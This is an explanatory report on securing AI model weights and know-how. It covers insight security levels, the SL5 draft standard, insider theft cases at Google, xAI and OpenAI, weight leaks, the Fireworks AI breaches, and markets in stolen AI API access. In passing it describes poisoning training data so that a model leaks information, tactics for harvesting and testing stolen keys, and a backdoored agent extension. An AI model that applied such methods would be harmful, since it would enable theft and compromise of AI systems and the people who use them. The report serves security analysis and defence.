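A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but it can't do the same with the know-how in its researchers' heads and notes. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to this know-how, which they call algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 specialists, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco, and kept the framework's attacker classes and nine categories.

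Their list has 44 methods, six of them new. Five of the new ones involve watching or talking to people: drawing out an idea in conversation, learning it from a former employee, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside the building, and surveillance from inside it. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks information it holds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the other 38 as inherited, but these do not match the earlier list item by item. For instance, distillation and password guessing no longer have separate entries, and seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants have been added.

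Ideas are harder to protect than files largely because they are smaller. A company has some chance of noticing or slowing a transfer of terabytes of weights. But participants in the workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Valuable ideas seemed no easier to protect than minor ones. If Larkfield's handler catches padded claims by comparing each photograph with the claimant's earlier ones, an engineer could explain the trick to a rival over lunch. Cutting the number of people who can read the weights from 50 to ten would not protect the trick if all 50 need to know it to do their jobs.

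The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. These levels add to the protection for weights, though a firm can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Their central principle is to divide up knowledge so that no employee has all of it. This conflicts with how researchers work, since they often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The conflict becomes severe at ISL5, which could also involve travel restrictions and living quarters on site.

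These judgements depend on who was asked. The specialists worried most about human intelligence, and three of the 20 were experts in it, while only one was an AI researcher. Participants from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, but some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The scores also have a different meaning from those for weights. Each expert gave a yes-or-no verdict on a method, and the team converted the combined verdicts to a five-point scale, so a high score probably reflects agreement that an attack is feasible more than a high chance of success.

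### Disputes about the scale, and work on SL5

The experts behind the weight study nearly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some specialists would therefore be more reassured than others by a firm's claim to have reached SL4.

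A single scale also hides differences within a class. RAND groups hackers with a million-dollar budget with unhappy employees because defending against either costs about the same, but the defences only partly overlap, so a firm could be strong against one and weak against the other. The analysis also mostly assumes that a state stealing weights is foreign and wants to stay hidden. A company would have a much harder time if its own government wanted the weights and was willing to use its powers at home. RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard, since a fixed list of measures can distract a firm from its own weak points.

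The SL5 Task Force is now trying to write such a standard for SL5, which RAND's researchers considered impossible to reach in 2024. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says it aims to let American AI laboratories switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It expects that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5.

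*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft. It consists of additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. It concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, with 2028 or 2029 as the target. Besides weights, the draft covers research software and the data going into and out of a model, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

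Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether any encrypted long-distance link can withstand attack by a leading state. If no link can, developers would have to move large amounts of data between sites on physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially, as one would expect if much of the harm from a theft falls on outsiders.

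The network in the draft also does not suit an owner that sells a digital worker, because it has no outside connections and serves development, training and internal use. Thiergart and colleagues chiefly have in mind a laboratory whose best models are worth more for in-house research than for sale to customers. Larkfield's handler has to answer insurers all day through an API. According to RAND, serving customers at SL5 would first require more research and development, probably including new tamper-resistant hardware.

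## Court records: theft by employees and other insiders

Insiders already have access that a hacker would have to gain. Court records show what some insiders have done with that access, and they are useful partly because the accused can respond. But an indictment or civil complaint contains only one side's accusations. A verdict is a finding, though an appeal may overturn it. A judge may dismiss a suit only because the accusations would be legally insufficient even if they were true.

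Three recent cases involve leading American AI companies: Google, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

| | Linwei Ding (Google) | Xuechen Li (xAI) | Abdulrahman Alfozan (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Confidential data-centre documents, through his job | Work on Grok | A product engineer's; allegedly none to the room he bugged |
| What he took | Chip and data-centre designs (jury's finding) | Confidential files (alleged) | Possibly recordings of meetings (alleged) |
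| How the company noticed | Uploads from China, then a talk to investors | Security logs, according to xAI | A device behind a television |
| Motive | His own start-up (judge's finding) | A job at OpenAI (alleged) | Unproven; prosecutors point to Saudi recruitment |
| Weights | None listed in the charges | None reported | None taken, according to OpenAI |

### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential documents on 21 May 2022. He pasted the text into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google logged file transfers, but prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads continued for almost a year. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical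 of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

The charges divide the trade secrets into seven categories, which cover Google's chips, the machines that hold them, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the categories includes model weights, so nobody could run Google's Gemini from these files. The files would be useful for building a data centre to train and run other models. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that a prosecutor told the jury the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

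Three weeks after the first upload, prosecutors said, the head of a young Chinese company emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding was running his own start-up, Zhisuan, without telling Google. Zhisuan planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. One of its documents mentioned the company's experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

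Google caught Ding uploading more files in December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Google then learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at his American office on days when Ding was abroad.

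Ding's lawyers argued, according to The Wire China, that he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work and was following a common path for Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. They said that he never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, and that the documents were not trade secrets. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

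Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But he threw out the espionage convictions in August. He said the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The uploads on which prosecutors based the charges had ended months earlier. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

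On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), the defence argued in its memorandum that Google had suffered no actual loss, and cited the judge's view that Ding never used the documents to build a product. An unused copy doesn't lower anyone's prices, so a small restitution order isn't a measure of what the designs would have been worth to a capable competitor.

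### Xuechen Li

Li was an engineer on Grok. In a complaint filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that he had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files from his work laptop shortly before resigning. The company said it found the transfer in its security logs and that Li admitted taking files when its representatives met him. No court has tested xAI's account of that admission in the rulings on OpenAI. In September 2025 a judge temporarily barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI. Such an order limits possible damage while a case continues, without deciding who is right.

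xAI also sued OpenAI, which could have made much more use of the information than Li could alone. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, she wrote, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

Lin also dismissed the second version of xAI's lawsuit in June, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She also noted that asking candidates about their previous work is a routine part of hiring (Konduparty, 2026). OpenAI says that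 Li never worked there and that it neither has nor wants xAI's secrets.

The reported accusations concern source code and training techniques rather than weights. Lin's ruling ended the case against OpenAI but did not decide whether Li took anything. xAI is suing Li separately over that question.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 on a base salary of $385,000. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports that a second device allegedly turned up five days later in an unattended bag. The authorities arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He had a ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

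Prosecutors allege that he modified the device so that no data would pass between it and the television, and that he encrypted its memory card. He had also asked one of OpenAI's AI agents which meeting rooms the executives used, according to a court filing described in The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). According to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the room, where staff discussed confidential technical and commercial matters.

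Prosecutors alleged no motive when they first released material on the case. A later filing described frequent WhatsApp messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested and were his to keep. By mid-October, prosecutors had not alleged that a foreign government directed him. A judge ordered his detention on 19 October.

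He had entered no reported plea by mid-October, and the law presumes him innocent. The public account therefore comes mostly from prosecutors and OpenAI, which says he took no weights, source code or customer data. Nothing released by then showed what the device recorded, or whether investigators had decrypted it. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anybody in the room mentioned a trade secret.

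If the accusations are true, the case involved surveillance from inside a building, one of the methods Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had added to their list in July.

### Are insider thieves disgruntled?

The alleged motives in these cases look more like ambition than grievance. Ding wanted his own company, Li allegedly had a new job, and Alfozan was allegedly waiting for his shares before considering a move. RAND, by contrast, describes the disgruntled employee as a typical insider.

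Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) at CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, found a similar pattern in 48 older cases. Their paper, *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, describes two kinds of thief. "Entitled independents" usually took material they had worked on, partly because they felt it belonged to them. "Ambitious leaders" had larger plans and often recruited others to help. Dissatisfaction, for instance over a refused pay rise or promotion, contributed to some thefts by entitled independents but played little part in the ambitious leaders' cases.

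Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak (2012) add in *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* that very few insiders stole intellectual property to sell it. Most wanted an advantage in a new job, a competing business of their own or an organisation abroad. Ding seems to have partly fit both types, since he told Google he wanted a record of his own work while he was planning a company around the same technology.

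Many of the thieves in CERT's files took material within 30 days of leaving, so CERT recommended closer monitoring of departing employees. Such monitoring would help in a case like Li's, if xAI's account is right. It would have come too late in Ding's case, because his main uploads began 19 months before he resigned and ended almost 8 months before. His undeclared outside business would have been a better warning sign.

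Grievances matter much more in sabotage. In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney and colleagues (2005) examined 49 sabotage incidents for CERT and the US Secret Service. Most of the saboteurs had a grievance, often after a dismissal or a dispute at work, and revenge was the most common motive. In a recent case, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

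The two crimes also call for different defences. A saboteur at Larkfield might alter the claims handler to approve padded claims, which clients would probably notice eventually. A thief, though, wants the handler to keep working as usual. Extra backups help Larkfield recover from sabotage, but each one is another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

CERT's findings come mostly from people who were caught, and from before today's AI industry existed. They are good evidence against assuming that insider thieves are mainly people with a grudge, but not a reliable estimate of how many AI engineers have a grudge. They also provide little evidence about spies, who have good reason to appear content.

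### Security as a condition of legal protection

The main American law on the subject is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The owner must show that somebody acquired, disclosed or used it improperly, for example by breaking a duty of confidence. Working out the same information independently is lawful, as is reverse engineering by itself. European Union law similarly requires reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

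Model weights can meet this definition if the owner keeps them on guarded servers, and so can Larkfield's fraud checklists. The open-weight model that Larkfield's handler is built on can't, so only the handler's additional training and wrapper could count as secrets.

Poor security makes copying easier and, because of this requirement, can also leave the owner without a trade secret claim. Suppose Larkfield keeps its checklists in a folder that every employee and client can open, with no confidentiality terms. A contractor can easily copy them, and Larkfield may have no trade secret to sue over.

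Ding's lawyers tried this argument. The indictment describes guards, badges, two-factor logins, monitoring of transfers, staff training and confidentiality agreements, and says that Google restricted the relevant secrets to employees whose jobs involved them. The defence replied that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and one of the lawyers said of Google's labels that "no one seemed to know what the system was." Some of the information had already appeared in patents.

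The jury still convicted Ding on every category, so reasonable measures evidently need not be very strict. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to weights. An owner could give access to far more people than that and still win in court, so a conviction is poor evidence that the stolen material was well protected.

### Money, injunctions and published weights

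An owner who wins a civil case can recover its losses and any further profit the thief made. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice those damages. For the theft that cost Larkfield $90 million, the total could reach $270 million, which no ordinary engineer could pay.

One reason to sue the recipient as well as the employee is that a rich competitor could pay damages. But the owner has to connect the recipient to the wrongdoing, and xAI failed to do so. A competitor does nothing wrong by hiring an engineer and benefiting from her general skill, but it may be liable if it asks her for the files or knows that she has brought them.

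Prison may deter employees more than damages do, though sentences vary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* reports that Anthony Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay about $756,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his prison term.

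Fast action often helps the owner more than compensation. A court can order a defendant to return files and stop using them. In extraordinary circumstances, it can have the files seized before the defendant hears about the case. These orders work best when one known person has the only stolen copy.

Injunctions work badly after publication. An injunction binds the parties, their agents and others who knowingly act with them, so it does not reach a stranger in another country who has downloaded the weights. A court also cannot make the information secret again. In 2004 a California appeal court overturned an injunction against Andrew Bunner, who had reposted a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely that the information was probably no longer a trade secret. Stolen weights on a public file-sharing network would raise the same problem. Larkfield could still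 sue the person who leaked the weights and ask websites to remove them, but its premium would depend on what people who already had copies did with them.

### What employment contracts can prevent

Larkfield might try to prevent the problem by forbidding its engineers to join a competitor. But California, where Google and OpenAI are based, enforces almost no such non-compete clauses against employees. The rules vary elsewhere. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a judge in Texas blocked it before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

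Trade secret law does not fill the gap. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows. The order against Li restricted the work he could do, and such a restriction is easier to justify when a company has evidence of copied files.

Even an enforceable non-compete clause only delays the loss, and a good training method may still be useful after a year's wait. The clause would also do little to stop an engineer who has gone abroad to start a company.

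Other terms are easier to enforce, such as requirements to keep secrets, return files and stay out of competing businesses while employed. Google's agreement contained all three, and prosecutors say that Ding broke them while assuring Google that he had deleted its files. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that one of his lawyers told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime. That is true, but a signed agreement helps the owner show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets and that the employee knew the rules. It cannot replace the technical safeguards that keep an employee from copying the weights.

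### Thefts that leave no public record

Court files probably overrepresent careless thieves. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still didn't notice it for more than a year and a half, and then found out because of a talk to investors. Someone who copied less, used the material quietly and never pitched a company might not have been caught.

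An owner that discovers a theft may still avoid court. A trial can expose its security to public criticism, as Google learned when the defence brought up the 160,000 people with access. In a private settlement, the owner gets the files back, or at least a promise to delete them, without alarming customers. Arbitration also keeps many employment disputes out of public view. Public cases can be hard to count too; a search for trade secret prosecutions, for example, would miss Alfozan's wiretapping charge. Leaks by licensed partners may also never lead to a case.

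The absence of stolen weights from these three cases is therefore weak evidence that insiders don't steal them. The cases do suggest that other things are also worth taking, since people who already had well-paid jobs targeted, or allegedly targeted, chip designs, source code and an executive's conversation.

American records also contain little about thefts from companies elsewhere, and American courts have trouble reaching suspects abroad. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes the prosecution of the Pangang companies, a Chinese state-owned group that spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summonses. The Justice Department permanently dropped the case in July 2026. The government can use sanctions instead, and *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October it imposed them on five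 Chinese entities tied to Ding. Sanctions can make it harder for a company to do business, but the government can impose them without proving in a criminal trial what the company received.

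## Incident reports: hackers, leaked models and stolen access

None of the three court cases involves stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of a model's weights, although hackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways and had got into Microsoft's email systems. Between 2022 and 2024, however, the weights of at least three models spread across the internet without their owners' permission.

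### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

NovelAI sells AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. In October 2022, days after it launched its image generator, someone broke into its code repositories. The company confirmed the break-in and said proprietary software and source code had leaked. The files that spread through file-sharing networks also contained the weights of its image models, which hobbyists ran at home and blended into their own models. NovelAI had built these models on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, so the stolen weights gave the thief only the extra training, as Larkfield's weights would.

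Meta lost control of its LLaMA language models without being hacked. In February 2023 it began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but programmers soon had the smaller versions running on laptops. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and let most businesses use it for free.

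The third model appeared in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. He suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, and said the model carried a watermark, which can help an owner trace a leak. The copy stored its weights less precisely to save space, so it was probably a little worse than the original.

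The number of thefts depends on the definition. If any release of weights against the owner's wishes counts, there had been at least three by early 2024. If an outsider must break in and take files the owner had shared with nobody, only NovelAI's case qualifies. If the files must also come from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, even NovelAI's case doesn't qualify. LLaMA was closer to the frontier, but whoever leaked it probably had a legitimate copy or got one from someone who did. Bengio and colleagues mention theft and leakage separately, in a passage about the attraction of expensive closed models, so they probably meant theft in the narrow sense.

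The three cases provide little evidence of what a leak costs. Meta was not selling LLaMA, and Mistral had newer models to sell. NovelAI had the most to lose, because it had just started charging for the model that leaked. It survived and later released better models, but outsiders can't tell from that how many customers it would have had without the leak.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models, including customised versions, for more than 10,000 companies. Hackers breached the company twice in October 2026, and it mentioned models in its second public bulletin about the breaches.

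On 6 October Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. According to the company's first bulletin, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached settings used in some customers' evaluation jobs, including API keys and other secrets that the customers had stored there. At that point Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models or training data.

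The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, criminals attacked the provider on 23 October. The next day they used it to reach those machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) puts the number of files in the tens of thousands, citing a person familiar with the matter.

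Fireworks published its second bulletin on 9 November, after investigating with the security firm Palo Alto Networks. It now said the first intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) attributes these losses to the second intrusion instead. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) adds that Fireworks found no effect on its main inference and training products.

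David and KIberblick both take "incomplete models" to mean incomplete weights. The phrase could refer to snapshots from unfinished training, which might run but perform worse than the final model. It could also mean that the intruder got only some of a model's files, which might be useless. But some of the files can be enough if the model is a customised version of a public one. Developers often store the customisation as a small separate file of changes, called an adapter, and a thief who has the adapter can download the rest for free. If Larkfield kept its handler with a hosting company in this form, the theft of that one file would be as bad as the theft of the whole model.

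Fireworks' admission is the closest thing in the public record to a confirmed theft of weights since the Safety Report appeared, but it falls well short of showing that a working model was stolen. The press accounts don't name a stolen model or a customer who lost one, and they don't mention any copy on the market. Fireworks links the first intrusion to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, so the thieves may have been after the keys and taken the models incidentally.

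Three of Fireworks' customers have published details of what they lost.

| | Notion | Cursor | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Office software | AI programming tool | Ride hailing |
| What Fireworks had | Customers' chats with Notion's AI | A key to records of Cursor's AI agents at work | Credentials for a store of licence data |
| What the attackers reached | Chat transcripts | The records, then other Cursor systems | Drivers' licence details |
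| Reported scale | Under 1% of workspaces | Under 0.05% of users had records exposed | Over 149,000 people |

Notion had used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to sort chats for a feature that showed customers how they used AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that hackers had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks a day later. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the hackers might have reached customers' data as well. Most of the chat transcripts had no label identifying the writer or the workspace. KIberblick reports that Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data, and Notion learned only during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some.

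Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack on the company to a key it had issued to Fireworks. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the key could only read files, mostly records from 2025 of what Cursor's programming agents had done. But some of them contained other credentials, which the attackers used to enter more systems. On 29 October they planted a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in Cursor's marketplace for add-ons. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the copy stayed there for about eleven hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempt to open a back door on their computers.

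An AI worker's activity records can therefore be as sensitive as the worker itself, because they may include the keys to every system it has used. A rival could also use them as examples of the worker's behaviour to train an imitation.

Uber lost personal data but, as far as its notices show, no part of an AI worker. In a notice described in Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), Uber said that somebody had used compromised credentials at a service provider. David says the credentials opened a cloud storage area that Uber had built for the provider. The credentials were valid, and Uber's alarms did not go off. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, puts the number of people affected at more than 149,000. All three companies point to Fireworks, but David cautions that no public statement confirms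 that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

### Why thieves go after hosting companies

Suppose a stolen claims handler would bring a criminal group $50,000. An operation costing $1 million, the most that RAND expects a crime syndicate to spend, would not be worthwhile against Larkfield alone. The same operation could bring in $5 million against a host that keeps a hundred such workers for different firms. A host therefore attracts more capable thieves than most of its customers would alone, and a single failure can hurt all of them.

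Hosting can still be the safer choice for a small firm. A host with thousands of customers can afford specialists and round-the-clock monitoring, which Larkfield probably can't. Moving to a host may make a loss less likely in an ordinary year, but it may also make it more likely that any loss hits many customers at once. The customer also has to trust promises it can't easily check, as Notion found.

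Thieves have a similar reason to attack any service that stores many firms' keys, even if it hosts no models. Microsoft (2026) describes a new layer of gateways and other systems between companies' users, data and models. One such service, Braintrust, stored its customers' keys for AI providers. After a breach, it asked customers to replace those keys. SecurityWeek reports that at least one customer was affected and three more saw suspicious jumps in their AI usage.

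Other AI developer platforms besides Fireworks also had incidents in October. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), who work for the security company Wiz, counted nine platforms that disclosed incidents that month, and added three more in early November. One of them, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw behind the attacks, but in every public account, the intruders had looked for stored settings, especially ones that gave access to AI models. Two of the platforms blamed attempts at distillation.

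### Mythos and Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had two losses that did not involve weights. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to a small group of large companies because hackers could misuse it. Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, reports that a small group of unauthorised users gained access anyway. Bloomberg, which broke the story, reported that they did so on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly by using one member's access as a worker at an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

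The group stole access to Mythos, with an insider's help if Bloomberg's account is right. Anthropic could therefore cut it off, but someone who had spent a day using the model to look for flaws in a bank's software would still have the list. Bloomberg's sources said the group had other interests and wasn't using the model for hacking.

The other loss involved a wrapper, the software around a model. On 31 March Anthropic accidentally included a file in a public update of Claude Code that let anybody recover the program's source code, reportedly around half a million lines. Copies spread quickly. Anthropic called it a packaging mistake caused by human error and said that no customer data or credentials had been exposed.

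The exposure was a leak because nobody had to steal anything. Competitors could study how Anthropic instructs its agent, manages its memory and connects it to tools, and they could build similar software around another model. They did not get the Claude models, which stayed on the servers of Anthropic and its cloud partners. Claude Code is probably worth much less to most programmers without Claude, but outsiders can't easily estimate how much of the product's value comes from the software around the model.

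### The trade in stolen access

The Mythos users seem to have acted out of curiosity, but most recent theft of access is done for profit. Sysdig, a security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024 and describes how the practice grew from scattered attacks into a market.

The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) lists phishing, leaked source code and badly configured systems among the ways thieves obtain API keys. One group, which Google calls UNC6993, set up a fake sign-up page for a club of AI users, with instructions to copy a block of text from the real service and paste it into the page. The text contained an active access token, which let the thieves get around passwords and second login checks.

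Malware gathers credentials in bulk. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, examined one collection posted on Telegram in August. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and held dozens of working API keys, along with thousands of unexpired tokens for technology and AI services.

Thieves then check that the keys work. Read and McCarthy followed two corporate keys traced to one of the hacked platforms. Within half an hour of the theft, somebody tested each key with a single request to Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then one to the cheaper Opus 5.5, which worked. For several days the keys carried only 14 to 120 calls a day, few enough to escape notice. Then one of them carried about 800,000 calls in thirty hours before somebody disabled it. About 90% of the calls succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models. The thieves could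 choose from many models and evidently preferred expensive ones, as one would expect if a stolen worker is worth more when its premium is high.

The people who steal the keys often leave the selling to others. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, describes services known as LLM Mixers, which pool stolen access and sell it by subscription. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers think it could make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. The service had several outages, probably because victims had found the thefts and cancelled the keys. Elsewhere, Techzine reports discounts of 40% to 60% at a marketplace called silver.inc, while Kirk has seen discounts of 70% to 90%.

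The best evidence on losses comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Mandiant, Google's breach-investigation business. Mandiant had handled several cases that year in finance, retail, technology and transport, across North and South America and Asia-Pacific. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they shut the thieves out. In one case, a supplier of Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night charges $60 a month, so it would need more than 16,000 monthly payments to take in that much.

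These figures are the amounts billed, and the theft may have cost much less. Suppose a thief uses an insurer's key for 10,000 hours of claims handling, which Larkfield sells for $32 an hour and which costs it $2 an hour to run. Larkfield bills the insurer $320,000 for work that cost it $20,000. If Larkfield cancels the bill, it loses the $20,000 and any sales it would have made to the thief's customers. If it insists on payment, it makes $300,000 from the theft but probably loses the client. A provider that always insisted on payment would have a weak reason to look for suspicious usage.

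Buyers of resold access get the original worker at a discount, so in theory resale should push down the owner's price as an exact copy would. But the supply is unreliable and ends when the victim notices, and few insurers would send their customers' claims through a criminal's server. Some buyers also can't buy legitimately, so selling to them takes no customers from the owner. Kirk thinks it highly probable that people in China use such services to get around restrictions on American models.

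Many cheap resellers open large numbers of fake accounts to collect free trials and promotional credits, so the provider bears the cost instead of a customer whose key was stolen. One service, Poison Claude, built its business on $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service, and a configuration mistake revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Kirk's company, Okta, saw someone make more than 105,000 attempts in a month to sign up for free trials at an AI video company, from only 251 internet addresses. A buyer may not be able to tell which kind of reseller they are paying, and a low price alone doesn't prove that a key was stolen.

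### Which incidents become public

Stolen access probably dominates this record partly because the victim gets a bill. A company that suddenly owes $100,000 for a day's AI use will ask why, but a thief who copies a model's weights and runs them elsewhere adds nothing to the owner's bill. The early leaks became known because somebody posted the files publicly. A rival or an intelligence service that wanted to keep an advantage would neither run up the owner's bill nor post the files.

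The law also affects what companies disclose. American states require notices when a breach exposes people's driving licence details, which is why figures for Uber's breach became public. On 14 November, EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) counted only 7,870 people, from filings in three states. Three days later the known total was about nineteen times as high. A stolen AI claims handler should contain no driving licence details, so Larkfield could often avoid disclosing the loss. Bengio and colleagues mention that several large developers have promised under a European code of practice to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but reporting an incident to a regulator doesn't necessarily make it public.

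Companies that disclose breaches often have to revise their accounts. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, then about a month later said "incomplete models" had been accessed. Notion first said its incident involved test data, then less than a week later said it involved customers' chats. A firm that says soon after a breach that it has found no sign of stolen weights may be honest and still be wrong.

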